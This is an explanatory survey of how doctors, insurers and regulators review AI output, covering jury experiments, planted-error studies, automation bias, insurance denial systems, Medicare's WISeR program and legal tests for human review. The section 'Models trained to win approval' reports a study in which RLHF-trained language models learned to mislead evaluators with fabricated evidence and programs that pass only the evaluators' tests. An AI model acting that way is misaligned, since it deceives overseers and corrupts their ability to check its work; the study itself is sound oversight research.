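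Military hospitals may treat all patients differently than civilian hospitals do, so simply comparing the two could mislead. Suppose active-duty patients got 8% less care on base than off base, and family members got 3% less. The 3% would reflect differences between the hospitals, and immunity from lawsuits could explain the remaining 5 percentage points. Frakes and Gruber also looked at closures of base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

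Both methods showed that hospital care fell by about 5% when patients could not sue. Diagnostic testing fell by 22%. As far as the researchers could measure, patients who could not sue were no more likely to die or be readmitted, which suggests that many of the extra tests given to patients who could sue did little good.

Frakes and Gruber call this evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are more often on salary, so they earn less from extra tests than many civilian doctors do, and active-duty patients are healthier than average. Frakes and Gruber also couldn't see which tests patients had asked for. Still, the result suggests that fear of lawsuits makes doctors more willing to approve a test than to refuse one. In an interview titled *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, Frakes and Gruber stressed that the effect on total US health spending is limited.

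### Disagreeing with an AI in front of a jury

An AI finding gives a patient's lawyer new evidence to cite. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking more than 1,300 people to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what they told the jurors about AI.

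| What jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often its "clear" results are wrong | 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but jurors judged it much more harshly when the AI had been right. Agreeing with the AI offered little protection by itself, and with groups this size the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance.

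Liability therefore gives a radiologist a reason to accept a flag beyond what it indicates about the patient. For example, a radiologist working without AI might dismiss a faint shadow if the chance of a bleed is below 2%. Her risk of losing a lawsuit is roughly the chance of a bleed times the chance that a jury sides with the patient. To keep that risk the same when using AI, she would have to lower her threshold to 1.5% for a shadow the AI has flagged, and could raise it to about 2.2% if the AI has reported nothing.

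An AI flag makes the radiologist less willing to overrule the AI but no better at reading scans. She will let more false flags through, so her review of flags becomes more of a formality. When the AI finds nothing, she still has a strong reason to look for herself, because half of the jurors sided against a radiologist who had missed the same bleed as the AI. Lawsuits therefore give her more reason to check the AI's "clear" results than its flags.

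This assumes that wrongly accepting a flag is safe for the radiologist. Often it is, since the patient gets an unnecessary scan and some anxious days. But a false report of a brain bleed could also stop a stroke patient from getting a clot-dissolving drug, and that patient might sue too. Bernstein and colleagues tested only missed abnormalities.

Telling jurors about the AI's error rates made them more lenient toward radiologists. This should make it safer to overrule a false flag, which would help restore scrutiny. But it also makes it safer to agree with an AI that finds nothing, as the fall from 50% to 33% shows, which weakens the radiologist's reason to search the scan herself.

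Jurors' decisions also varied with how the radiologist used the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment by the same team, in which the AI flagged the bleed but the radiologist again missed it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient when told that the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the flag. Only 74 of 140 (53%) did when told that the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when jurors heard nothing about AI. A second reading takes time, however, and AJMC (2026) notes that it might not reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

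For treatment recommendations, the legal pressure depends on whether the AI proposes standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) first tested this on 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane et al., 2026) repeated the experiment and added Germany, where courts rely on medical experts instead of juries. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy dose, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

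| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US public | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | No | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | No | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Among the US participants, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points regardless of the dose, and choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A doctor who rejects an AI's recommendation of standard care loses both advantages. If the AI recommends an unusual dose, the doctor can have either the AI's support or the protection of standard care, and participants in all three groups rated accepting and rejecting such advice about equally. Liability therefore discourages doctors from refusing conventional AI advice but leaves them fairly free to refuse unconventional advice.

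These differences are modest on a seven-point scale, and participants rated even the least popular decision above the midpoint. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and most malpractice cases settle before a jury hears them. It is also unclear how often a jury would learn that a doctor had overruled an AI, though *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep a permanent record of AI findings with the images.

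None of these experiments measured what radiologists do when they fear such a verdict. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, thinks radiologists already risk too much by disagreeing with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary follow-up as a result. The military study makes this plausible, since doctors there ordered more tests when patients could sue, but it ended in 2013 and did not involve AI.

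## Experiments in which experts review AI output with planted errors

Ordinary records seldom show whether an approved output was sound, so researchers plant known errors to measure how often experts catch an AI system's mistakes. They can also give every reviewer the same errors, so that nobody scores worse just because their errors were harder to catch.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a model makes on its own. They are also usually far more common than errors in a product a hospital would buy, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. Reviewers in an experiment can easily reject an output, because no patient will complain and no other work is waiting. Few should therefore approve something they think is wrong, so when they miss an error, the likely cause is inability or inattention.

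### Faulty replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the kind of AI-drafted replies that doctors send through patient portals. They asked 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 drafts in a simulation. Four drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

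- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed two-thirds of the errors on average, a hit rate of about one-third. Only one doctor caught all four errors, and between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. With so few doctors and errors, the true hit rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The false-alarm rate is harder to define, because a doctor who rewrites a sound draft may simply prefer different words. Even if it were zero, the doctors' discrimination (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) would be only about 0.33.

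At least 13 doctors missed each error, and at most nine sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four doctors edited each draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of review would have counted these doctors as careful.

Afterward, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. All but one of the doctors had sent at least one message with an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe. Those 15 may have been judging the drafts as a whole, most of which were fine. A hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey would not have learned about the missed errors.

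Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, doctors could catch an even smaller share of errors in a clinic, where far fewer than four drafts in 18 should contain a serious error. But they may take more care when a real child is ill.

A primary care doctor should know the signs of a blood clot, so missing them looks like inattention. Vaccination guidance changes often, and a doctor who let the old advice through may not have known the new advice. The missed ketoacidosis is harder to classify. Only five of the 20 doctors caught it. No comparison group answered the same messages without a draft, so some doctors might have missed it on their own. Others might have thought of it if they hadn't first read a plausible explanation about a stomach virus. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by having other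 doctors reply without drafts and asking those who missed an error to reread the message with no time limit.

### Bad advice on a diagnosis

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary medical references and advice from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got the model's advice unaltered, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

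Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some faulty advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. Chance is very unlikely to explain either gap.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap comes from the other three cases, in which doctors who got bad advice made the right first choice about 62% of the time. That is nearly twice the hit rate in Biro and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because these doctors had more than 12 minutes per case. But they could choose whether to consult the AI, so some may have avoided the error by never reading the advice.

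Every doctor in the trial had access to AI advice, so the results don't show whether AI made them worse than they would have been alone. Advice that was wrong half the time still helped if doctors would have scored 65% without it, but did harm if they would have scored 80%. An unaided group would also have shown how many doctors could solve these cases at all, which would have helped separate errors they couldn't catch from errors they missed through inattention. A later trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy and again gave everyone advice with errors in three of six cases.

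Experience may help more than a short course. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 ratings in the main set wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Discrimination |
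|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 0.06 |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 0.28 |

In the last column, a correct rating after a wrong suggestion counts as a hit, and a wrong rating after a right suggestion counts as a false alarm. By this measure, the inexperienced radiologists' review was nominal. The measure may slightly understate how often they caught errors, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but then chose another wrong rating isn't credited with a hit.

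Anyone who approved every "AI" suggestion in the main set would have been right 70% of the time. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have been right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%. Most of these experts therefore did worse than if they had approved every suggestion.

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but experienced radiologists corrected more than twice the share of wrong suggestions that inexperienced ones did. This suggests that inexperienced radiologists accepted wrong suggestions partly because they could not recognize the errors, although experienced radiologists may also have been more willing to trust their own judgment. As in Qazi and colleagues' trial, nobody worked without advice, so the experiment does not rule out that the images with wrong suggestions were difficult ones that many inexperienced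 radiologists would have misjudged anyway.

### Errors doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have reached the same wrong answer independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, based on a set of difficult cases. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses. The doctor could see the suggestions in 140 consultations, chosen at random, and they were hidden in the other 120.

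The assistant's errors were its own rather than planted, and the researchers could identify them because each case had an established diagnosis. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) if it was hidden. So about 70% of the agreement with visible wrong suggestions would probably have occurred even if they had been hidden. The 17-point difference may reflect over-reliance, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 37 points.

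The researchers' counts also show how often doctors departed from correct suggestions, assuming that the assistant was right in all the other consultations.

| | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's diagnosis differed from a wrong suggestion | 22 of 51 (43%) | 28 of 47 (60%) |
| Doctor's diagnosis differed from a correct suggestion | 16 of 89 (18%) | 26 of 73 (36%) |
| Discrimination | 0.25 | 0.24 |

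Doctors who saw the suggestions were less likely to depart from them, and the drop was about the same whether the suggestion was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, seeing the suggestions shifted the doctors' criterion but left their ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones roughly unchanged. Their diagnoses still improved, because the assistant was right more often than not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors and cases, the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the correct one rose from 62% to 75%.

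The assistant seemed to help more with harder cases. Accuracy rose by 44 points in the hardest quarter of consultations and fell by 8 points in the easiest. But chance alone would produce some of this pattern, because the researchers measured difficulty by how badly unassisted doctors had done on the same cases. If those doctors were unlucky with a case, it would look hard and the assistant would seem to help, while a case they happened to get right would look easy and leave no room for improvement.

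Doctors in this experiment seem to have agreed with wrong suggestions mostly because they could not diagnose the cases themselves, since they often reached the same wrong diagnosis without seeing the suggestion. The conditions made this likely, because the researchers had picked hard cases and the doctors could not order a scan or look anything up. At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, found no sign in doctors' notes that they were copying a chatbot's assessments.

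### Models trained to win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers, can reward errors that the raters miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct, after reading the model's choice and its argument. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

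Collecting human ratings throughout training would have been too expensive, so the researchers trained the models with automatic scores instead. For the reading task, they separately used two scoring models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and the other from chatbot users' general preferences. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because programmers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

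| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved, before and after training | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. On the reading task, after the models were trained on judgments of similar arguments, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

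After training, the models' errors were harder to find. On the reading task, the trained model still made up evidence, but the evidence looked more convincing and the argument was more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Incorrect programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the tests in the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

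Evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' outputs. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A drop in effort can't explain the extra mistakes, so inability is a better explanation than inattention. Some of that inability may have come from the time limit, though. The correct answers to the reading questions came from people who had no time limit, so a careful reader could find them.

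When the researchers trained models to be correct instead, the models' wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, which matters wherever reviewers' approvals are used in training. If a clinic trained its drafting tool to produce more of the replies that doctors send unedited, some approvals would reward serious errors, because more than a third of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study sent each faulty draft unedited.

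The size of the effect may not carry over to current AI systems or to medical experts. Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024, and their evaluators were not licensed professionals. A stronger model may make fewer mistakes, and a specialist may notice fabricated evidence that a freelancer would accept.

### When the AI is more accurate than the doctor

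A reviewer's false alarms matter more when the AI is more accurate. In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which tests to order. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

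In the hardest test, MAI-DxO got 83% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, according to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* ("'Better than a doctor': Microsoft unveils diagnostic tool MAI-DxO"). Doctors got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

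Suppose a doctor reviews the system's diagnoses on 1,000 of the hardest cases, of which 830 are right and 170 are wrong. If she catches a third of the wrong ones and her own diagnosis is right in 36% of those, she fixes about 20 errors. She adds more errors than she fixes if she also replaces more than 20 of the 830 correct diagnoses, or about 2.5%. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, doctors who got sound advice still chose a wrong first diagnosis in 9.5% of cases. At that rate, she would add about 79 errors while fixing 20. She could do better by sending the cases she doubts to a specialist instead of substituting her own diagnosis.

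Specialists might also narrow the gap with the AI, because the doctors in Microsoft's study were internists and general practitioners, and specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and didn't show how patients would fare. But AI can score high even without Microsoft's panel of AI "doctors". *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model, got 78.6% of cases right without it.

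epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which o1, an older OpenAI model, outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real patients' cases from an emergency department. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that naming a tricky final diagnosis doesn't necessarily reflect clinical practice. A doctor reviewing an AI's proposal must often decide whether to treat now, wait or order another test, and these studies provide less evidence about whether AI or doctors do that better.

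Doctors don't always follow good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half had access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sánchez reports that the model scored 92% on its own. The doctors would apparently have done much better by copying its answers, although they may have asked worse questions than the researchers did and so received worse advice.

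Using AI may also make doctors worse at judging it. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterward. This comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in which patients came. But if the doctors did become less skilled at finding growths, they would also be less likely to notice one that the AI had missed.

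## AI checkpoints in health care and insurance

Clinics' software logs, which record how often staff use AI output, give little sign that clinicians accept it wholesale. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies, a figure that presumably covers only the messages they answered, since 80% of messages got no reply. Better prompts (the instructions given to the model) raised use from 12% to 20%.

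Clinicians who use few of an AI tool's drafts can appear to be screening out errors even when they aren't. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of them faulty, and clinicians use 194 without regard to quality. They will leave about 81% of the faulty drafts unused, which could be mistaken for a high detection rate, but they will reject sound drafts at the same rate. About ten of the drafts they use will be faulty. Whether those errors reach patients depends on how carefully the clinicians read the drafts, which a usage log doesn't record.

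### Ignoring drafts and sending them unread

Clinicians have good reason to ignore many AI-drafted replies to patients. Dartmouth researchers analyzed 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and found that AI replies were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions or contained irrelevant or wrong medical details. Correcting such a draft can take longer than writing a reply from scratch. Tim Burdick's colleagues say drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages, but the researchers have not yet measured how long editing takes.

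Time pressure can lead doctors either to ignore AI-drafted replies or to approve them without checking them. Suppose a doctor can write a reply in 60 seconds. Reading the AI's draft, checking it against the record and correcting it takes 80 seconds, while skimming and sending it takes 10. A doctor who feels obliged to check every draft saves time by writing her own reply instead, and one who trusts the tool saves even more by sending the draft after a glance. The busier they are, the less likely either is to review the draft properly.

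The same doctor might ignore a long AI draft when the answer is "yes, with food" and, that same afternoon, send another unread when the answer would take five minutes to write. This may be why doctors in live clinics use few drafts, while those whom Biro and colleagues asked to review every draft let most of the planted errors through.

A product's design can also make blind approval harder. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of 2,069 patients who were due to see one of 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients, chosen at random, first described their symptoms to a chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on the report. Their consultations lasted 3.1 minutes with patients who had used the chatbot on their own and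 4.4 minutes with patients who hadn't used it.

The researchers looked for signs of copying by training a program to tell the specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from their notes on other patients. The program did little better than guessing. But to prevent copying, the researchers had arranged for specialists to see the chatbot's report only on the patient's phone, so a specialist who wanted to use its words would have had to type them out.

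Specialists could still have adopted the chatbot's conclusions in their own words. Of the 72 who found it useful for making decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features. When specialists recorded a diagnosis, it agreed with the chatbot's at least 92% of the time. They may have reached most of these diagnoses independently. If the chatbot was usually right, a few errors adopted from it would hardly change the notes as a whole, and the trial had no planted errors that could have revealed whether specialists were adopting its mistakes.

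### Insurance denials in batches

In insurance, the software often recommends denying a claim, and the gatekeeper is a doctor who works for the insurer. If the doctor rubber-stamps a wrong denial, the patient is left with a bill the insurer should have paid.

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. PXDX compares each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors signed PXDX denials in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. PXDX is much simpler than a modern AI system, but it puts the reviewing doctor in a similar position.

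Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that average speed. The company sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

Nobody can judge a patient's medical needs in 1.2 seconds without the patient's file. If the former employees are right, even a conscientious doctor could not have caught a wrong denial without stopping to ask for the records. Cigna had organized the work so that doctors lacked the information to evaluate denials and also gave them little attention.

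One of the denied claims was for a vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, but an outside reviewer who read the records decided the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and it denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to give further details. It added that the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't keep anyone from getting care. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that the company used the system to deny claims quickly.

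These accounts are still in dispute in a California lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, which the plaintiffs were allowed to amend. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment.

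By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides asked the court to give the plaintiffs until October 29 to file their arguments for a class action and Cigna until January 2027 to reply. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares each patient with a database of about six million others (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

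The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict program in place of doctors. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), their contract claims survived because the company had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth replies that it doesn't use nH Predict to make these decisions.

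Both accounts could be partly true. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a doctor may have formal authority over each decision while the program has real authority. Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticizes the industry, reports that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. An employee who disagreed with the projection would then have good reason to follow it anyway. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff who recommend care, which may show how strong the pressure was. The court also ordered documents on whether the company had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, but it did not order the release of the program's source code.

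The court cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't isolate the program's effect, because other practices may have changed at the same time. Evidence before the court also indicates that naviHealth uses nH Predict only for skilled nursing facilities, not for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals.

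The complaint about nH Predict alleges that patients who appealed denials won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. Potter explains that this is the source of the 90% error rate many critics cite. Of 10,000 denials, these figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials could be nearly all right or nearly all wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some may win by submitting documents that the first reviewer never saw.

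Appeals were more common across all private Medicare plans. In 2023, these plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval. By Potter's figures, patients appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so the plans reversed roughly one denial in ten.

Neither lawsuit has established whether the doctors' reviews were real. Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case until December 31, 2026, to request class certification and sets a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027.

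### Medicare's WISeR model

In January 2026, the US government began its own test of AI review in traditional Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. In six states, the WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) program requires advance approval for certain treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies use AI to help assess the requests, and CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. If a doctor doesn't ask for approval, the claim goes through a medical review before Medicare pays it, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

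The clinicians seem to change many outcomes. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests in Texas are approved on first submission, rising to 84% after physician review. If the whole increase came from the physicians, they approved 22 of every 38 requests that reached them, or 58%, so they weren't automatically confirming every AI refusal. But the AI may have referred unclear cases to them without recommending refusal, and patients' doctors may have supplied missing documents in the meantime. The figures also don't show whether the physicians approved the right requests.

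The companies have a financial reason to refuse requests. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that CMS pays them a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Like the bonus for refusing sick leave in Carlsen and Nyborg's model, this payment can make reviewers stricter without making them more accurate. The digital rights group EFF also objects that AI recommendations often influence the people who are supposed to check them.

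CMS has tried to offset the incentive. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. According to a question-and-answer sheet hosted by Warren County, New Jersey, companies also bear the cost of unlimited resubmissions, and CMS audits their decisions against Medicare's coverage rules. Inaccurate decisions lower a company's pay and can lead CMS to remove it from the program.

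The audits are a more direct test than a signature because they check whether the decision was right. But to measure what the clinicians contribute, CMS would also need to record what the AI recommended before their review. Otherwise, a company with a good AI system and careless reviewers could pass.

EFF sued for records of the program. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes that the first 1,000 pages show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. Hanson describes letters from a later release, which show that CMS confronted four of the six companies within three months of the launch. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when it was supposed to decide within three days. CMS also told Washington's contractor that its pattern of denials raised questions. Hanson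 notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

*Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarizes a study by Neprash and Barnett of WISeR's first six months. Steroid injections in the back fell by about 15% and other targeted services by about 20% compared with other states, while services outside the program didn't change significantly. Some doctors may have stopped requesting treatments they expected WISeR to refuse. Aghion and Tirole warned that a count of refusals would miss this kind of deterrence. Others may have given up because of the delays. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients had previously received within about two weeks. The declines don't show how much of the forgone treatment was wasteful.

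WISeR is due to run until the end of 2031. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee approved a ban on funding the program, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that left WISeR running expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to stop it.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

WISeR keeps a clinician involved in every refusal indefinitely, whereas Utah has tried using doctors to test an AI system and then withdrawing them. In January 2026, the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, to have an AI system renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. The pilot excludes controlled drugs such as opioids. At launch, the plan was for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the system would handle renewals in that class on its own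 and pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

The strength of the evidence from 250 reviews depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they would catch every serious error and find none, the true error rate is probably below 1.2% (with 95% confidence). If they would catch only a third, as in Biro and colleagues' simulation, finding none shows only that the rate is probably below 3.6%. Planting errors among the 250 would help measure how many the reviewers catch. A dangerous combination of drugs that occurs once in a thousand renewals might not appear among the 250 at all, so it would be sensible to keep auditing a sample after the doctors stop approving each renewal.

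Before the pilot, Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is encouraging, but it measures agreement with doctors in urgent care, not in renewing prescriptions. Safe renewal often depends on noticing what has changed in the patient since a doctor first wrote the prescription, such as a pregnancy or failing kidneys.

### How the law tests for human review

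Laws on automated decisions have to define what counts as human review. Some define it mainly by the reviewer's qualifications and powers, including training, authority and the ability to stop the system, while others define it by what the reviewer did in the case.

| Rule | Applies from | Reviewer's powers | Reviewer's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 25, 2018 | Authority and competence to change the decision | How heavily the decision relies on the automated output |
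| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for regulated products | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | Hardly examined, except for some biometric systems |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | February 5, 2026 | Relevant to whether involvement is meaningful | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision |
| California SB 1120 | January 1, 2025 | License and competence in the clinical issue | Consideration of the patient's history and circumstances |

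Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An organization could try to avoid this rule by adding a person who signs off on every decision. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must therefore have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

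The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated credit scores and banks decided whether to lend. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan almost every time the score was low.

The SCHUFA test depends on how much the output influences decisions in practice, so it is harder to satisfy by pointing to the reviewer's job title. But high agreement between the reviewer and the system is as ambiguous here as it was with the Durham police tool, so a court would also have to ask what the reviewer checked, or what happened when the system was wrong.

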